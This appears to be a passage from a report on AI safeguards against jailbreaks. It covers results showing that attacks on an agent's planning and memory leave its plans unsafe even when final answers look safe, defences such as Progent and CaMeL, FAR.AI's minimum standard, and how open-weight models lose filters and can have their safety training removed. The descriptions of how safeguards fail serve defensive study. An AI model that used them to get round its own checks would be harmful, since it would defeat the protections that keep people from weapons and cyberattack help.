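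| Attack on planning | 11.5% | 91.5% | Not reported |
| Same attack, with Self-Eval | 0.0% | 93.6% | Not reported |
| Attack on memory | 17.3% | Not reported | 93.2% |
| Same attack, with Self-Eval | 0.0% | Not reported | 95.7% |

Nearly all of the agent's plans were unsafe, both under the attack on planning and with Self-Eval in use. Someone who checked only the final answers would miss this and conclude that the attack had done nothing and that Self-Eval had solved the problem completely. Self-Eval also raised the average response time under the planning attack from about two minutes to more than eight.

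The percentages are consistent with a test of about 50 tasks, so the small differences in final answers mean little, but the rise in unsafe planning from 26% to over 90% is too large to be chance. The results for tool use are harder to interpret, because the judge rated 75% of the agent's tool interactions unsafe even with no attack. The tasks themselves are harmful, so an agent may make an unsafe search and then refuse to finish.

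If a chatbot hides its reasoning, an unsafe plan that never reaches the answer may do no harm. But an agent's next step may be an action that an output filter can't undo. Poisoned memory can also affect later conversations, long after a filter has approved the original answer. In tests, the attack's text was retrieved from memory in every condition, whichever defence was used.

Stopping this requires checks between the steps. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and inputs, and any change that would give the agent more power needs approval. This limits what a jailbroken agent can do, but it doesn't stop the model from writing dangerous instructions as text. Another system, CaMeL, keeps untrusted data from changing what an agent does. It treats the user's own request as trustworthy, so it works better against prompt injection than against jailbreaks.

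The exact rates probably don't apply to the largest models. Both models were small, the results for jailbreaks and agents came only from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and commercial services use filters trained for the purpose. The two models also differed from each other, which is a good reason not to predict a third model's results from theirs. The point about final answers is more general because it depends on when an output filter runs. A larger model might make fewer unsafe plans, but a filter that reads only its answer would still miss them.

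### FAR.AI's minimum standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard in July 2026. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak using the leaderboard's 67 techniques, alone or combined, can reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard in July.

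The standard specifies the attacks a model should withstand and leaves the choice of defences to the developer. Besides the monitors and filters described above, Timm and colleagues recommend training models to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, and using methods such as deliberative alignment to teach them to reason about conflicts between the two. They also recommend testing combinations of jailbreaks and adding the successful ones to future tests.

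*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls its test a minimum because passing doesn't show that a model is secure. The test leaves out attacks that adapt to the target, other kinds of harm, and failures that don't involve misuse. Failing is more informative because the techniques are mostly public and several developers already use defences that stop them, so a model that fails is weaker than current engineering allows. The paper says that fixing these weaknesses needs no scientific breakthrough.

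The performance of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol supports the claim that other companies could reach the same level of defence. Their developers had each spent more than a year improving layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with ChatGPT Agent two months later. The models' performance can't show which layers made the difference, because outside testers see only the result of the whole system. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, as having been "fairly bearish" until recently about whether effective defences were possible.

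FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, use it to choose which models to test more closely, and cite it in international agreements. The standard sets no limit on over-refusal, which is a serious gap for those uses. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that gives models credit both for refusing harmful requests, including under common attacks, and for answering harmless ones.

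A fixed minimum also doesn't determine how much more protection a more capable model needs. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* identifies this as an open problem, along with how to judge whether safeguards work and how to compare them.

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted copy of its report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. None of them appears to have responded publicly to the standard. Several of them belong to the industry body whose severity scale Ferreira describes, but that scale grades individual jailbreaks and doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

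Newer models still fail some tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, it gives 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 44% for Gemini and 13% for GPT. These rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks, because a single successful attempt is a much weaker result than a universal jailbreak.

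### What public weights take away

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately, without the input and output filters or the monitors of reasoning and activations. The developer can't check who these users are, review what they do or update their copies.

Safety training remains when users run a model themselves, because it is part of the weights. But they can remove it with further training, as Panfilov and colleagues did to make their attackers. This is often unnecessary because simple jailbreaks work, as Struppek and colleagues found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. People running the model can also interfere directly with how it generates text, which a closed service can prevent.

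Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge before they publish a model. Mia and colleagues describe one such method, Eraser. It protects only against harmful topics that its users have listed in advance, and it requires a model that already has safety training.

An honest company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can still use every layer, including a detector like MTK, which needs access to activations that customers of a closed service don't get. These layers protect the company's service and may stop attackers who can't afford the hardware to run the model themselves, but they don't stop someone who downloads the weights. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models also did worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents.

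Closed models would lose the same layers if someone stole their weights. *ai companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* argues that criminals might steal and publish the weights, so developers that rely on safeguards also need strong protection against theft.
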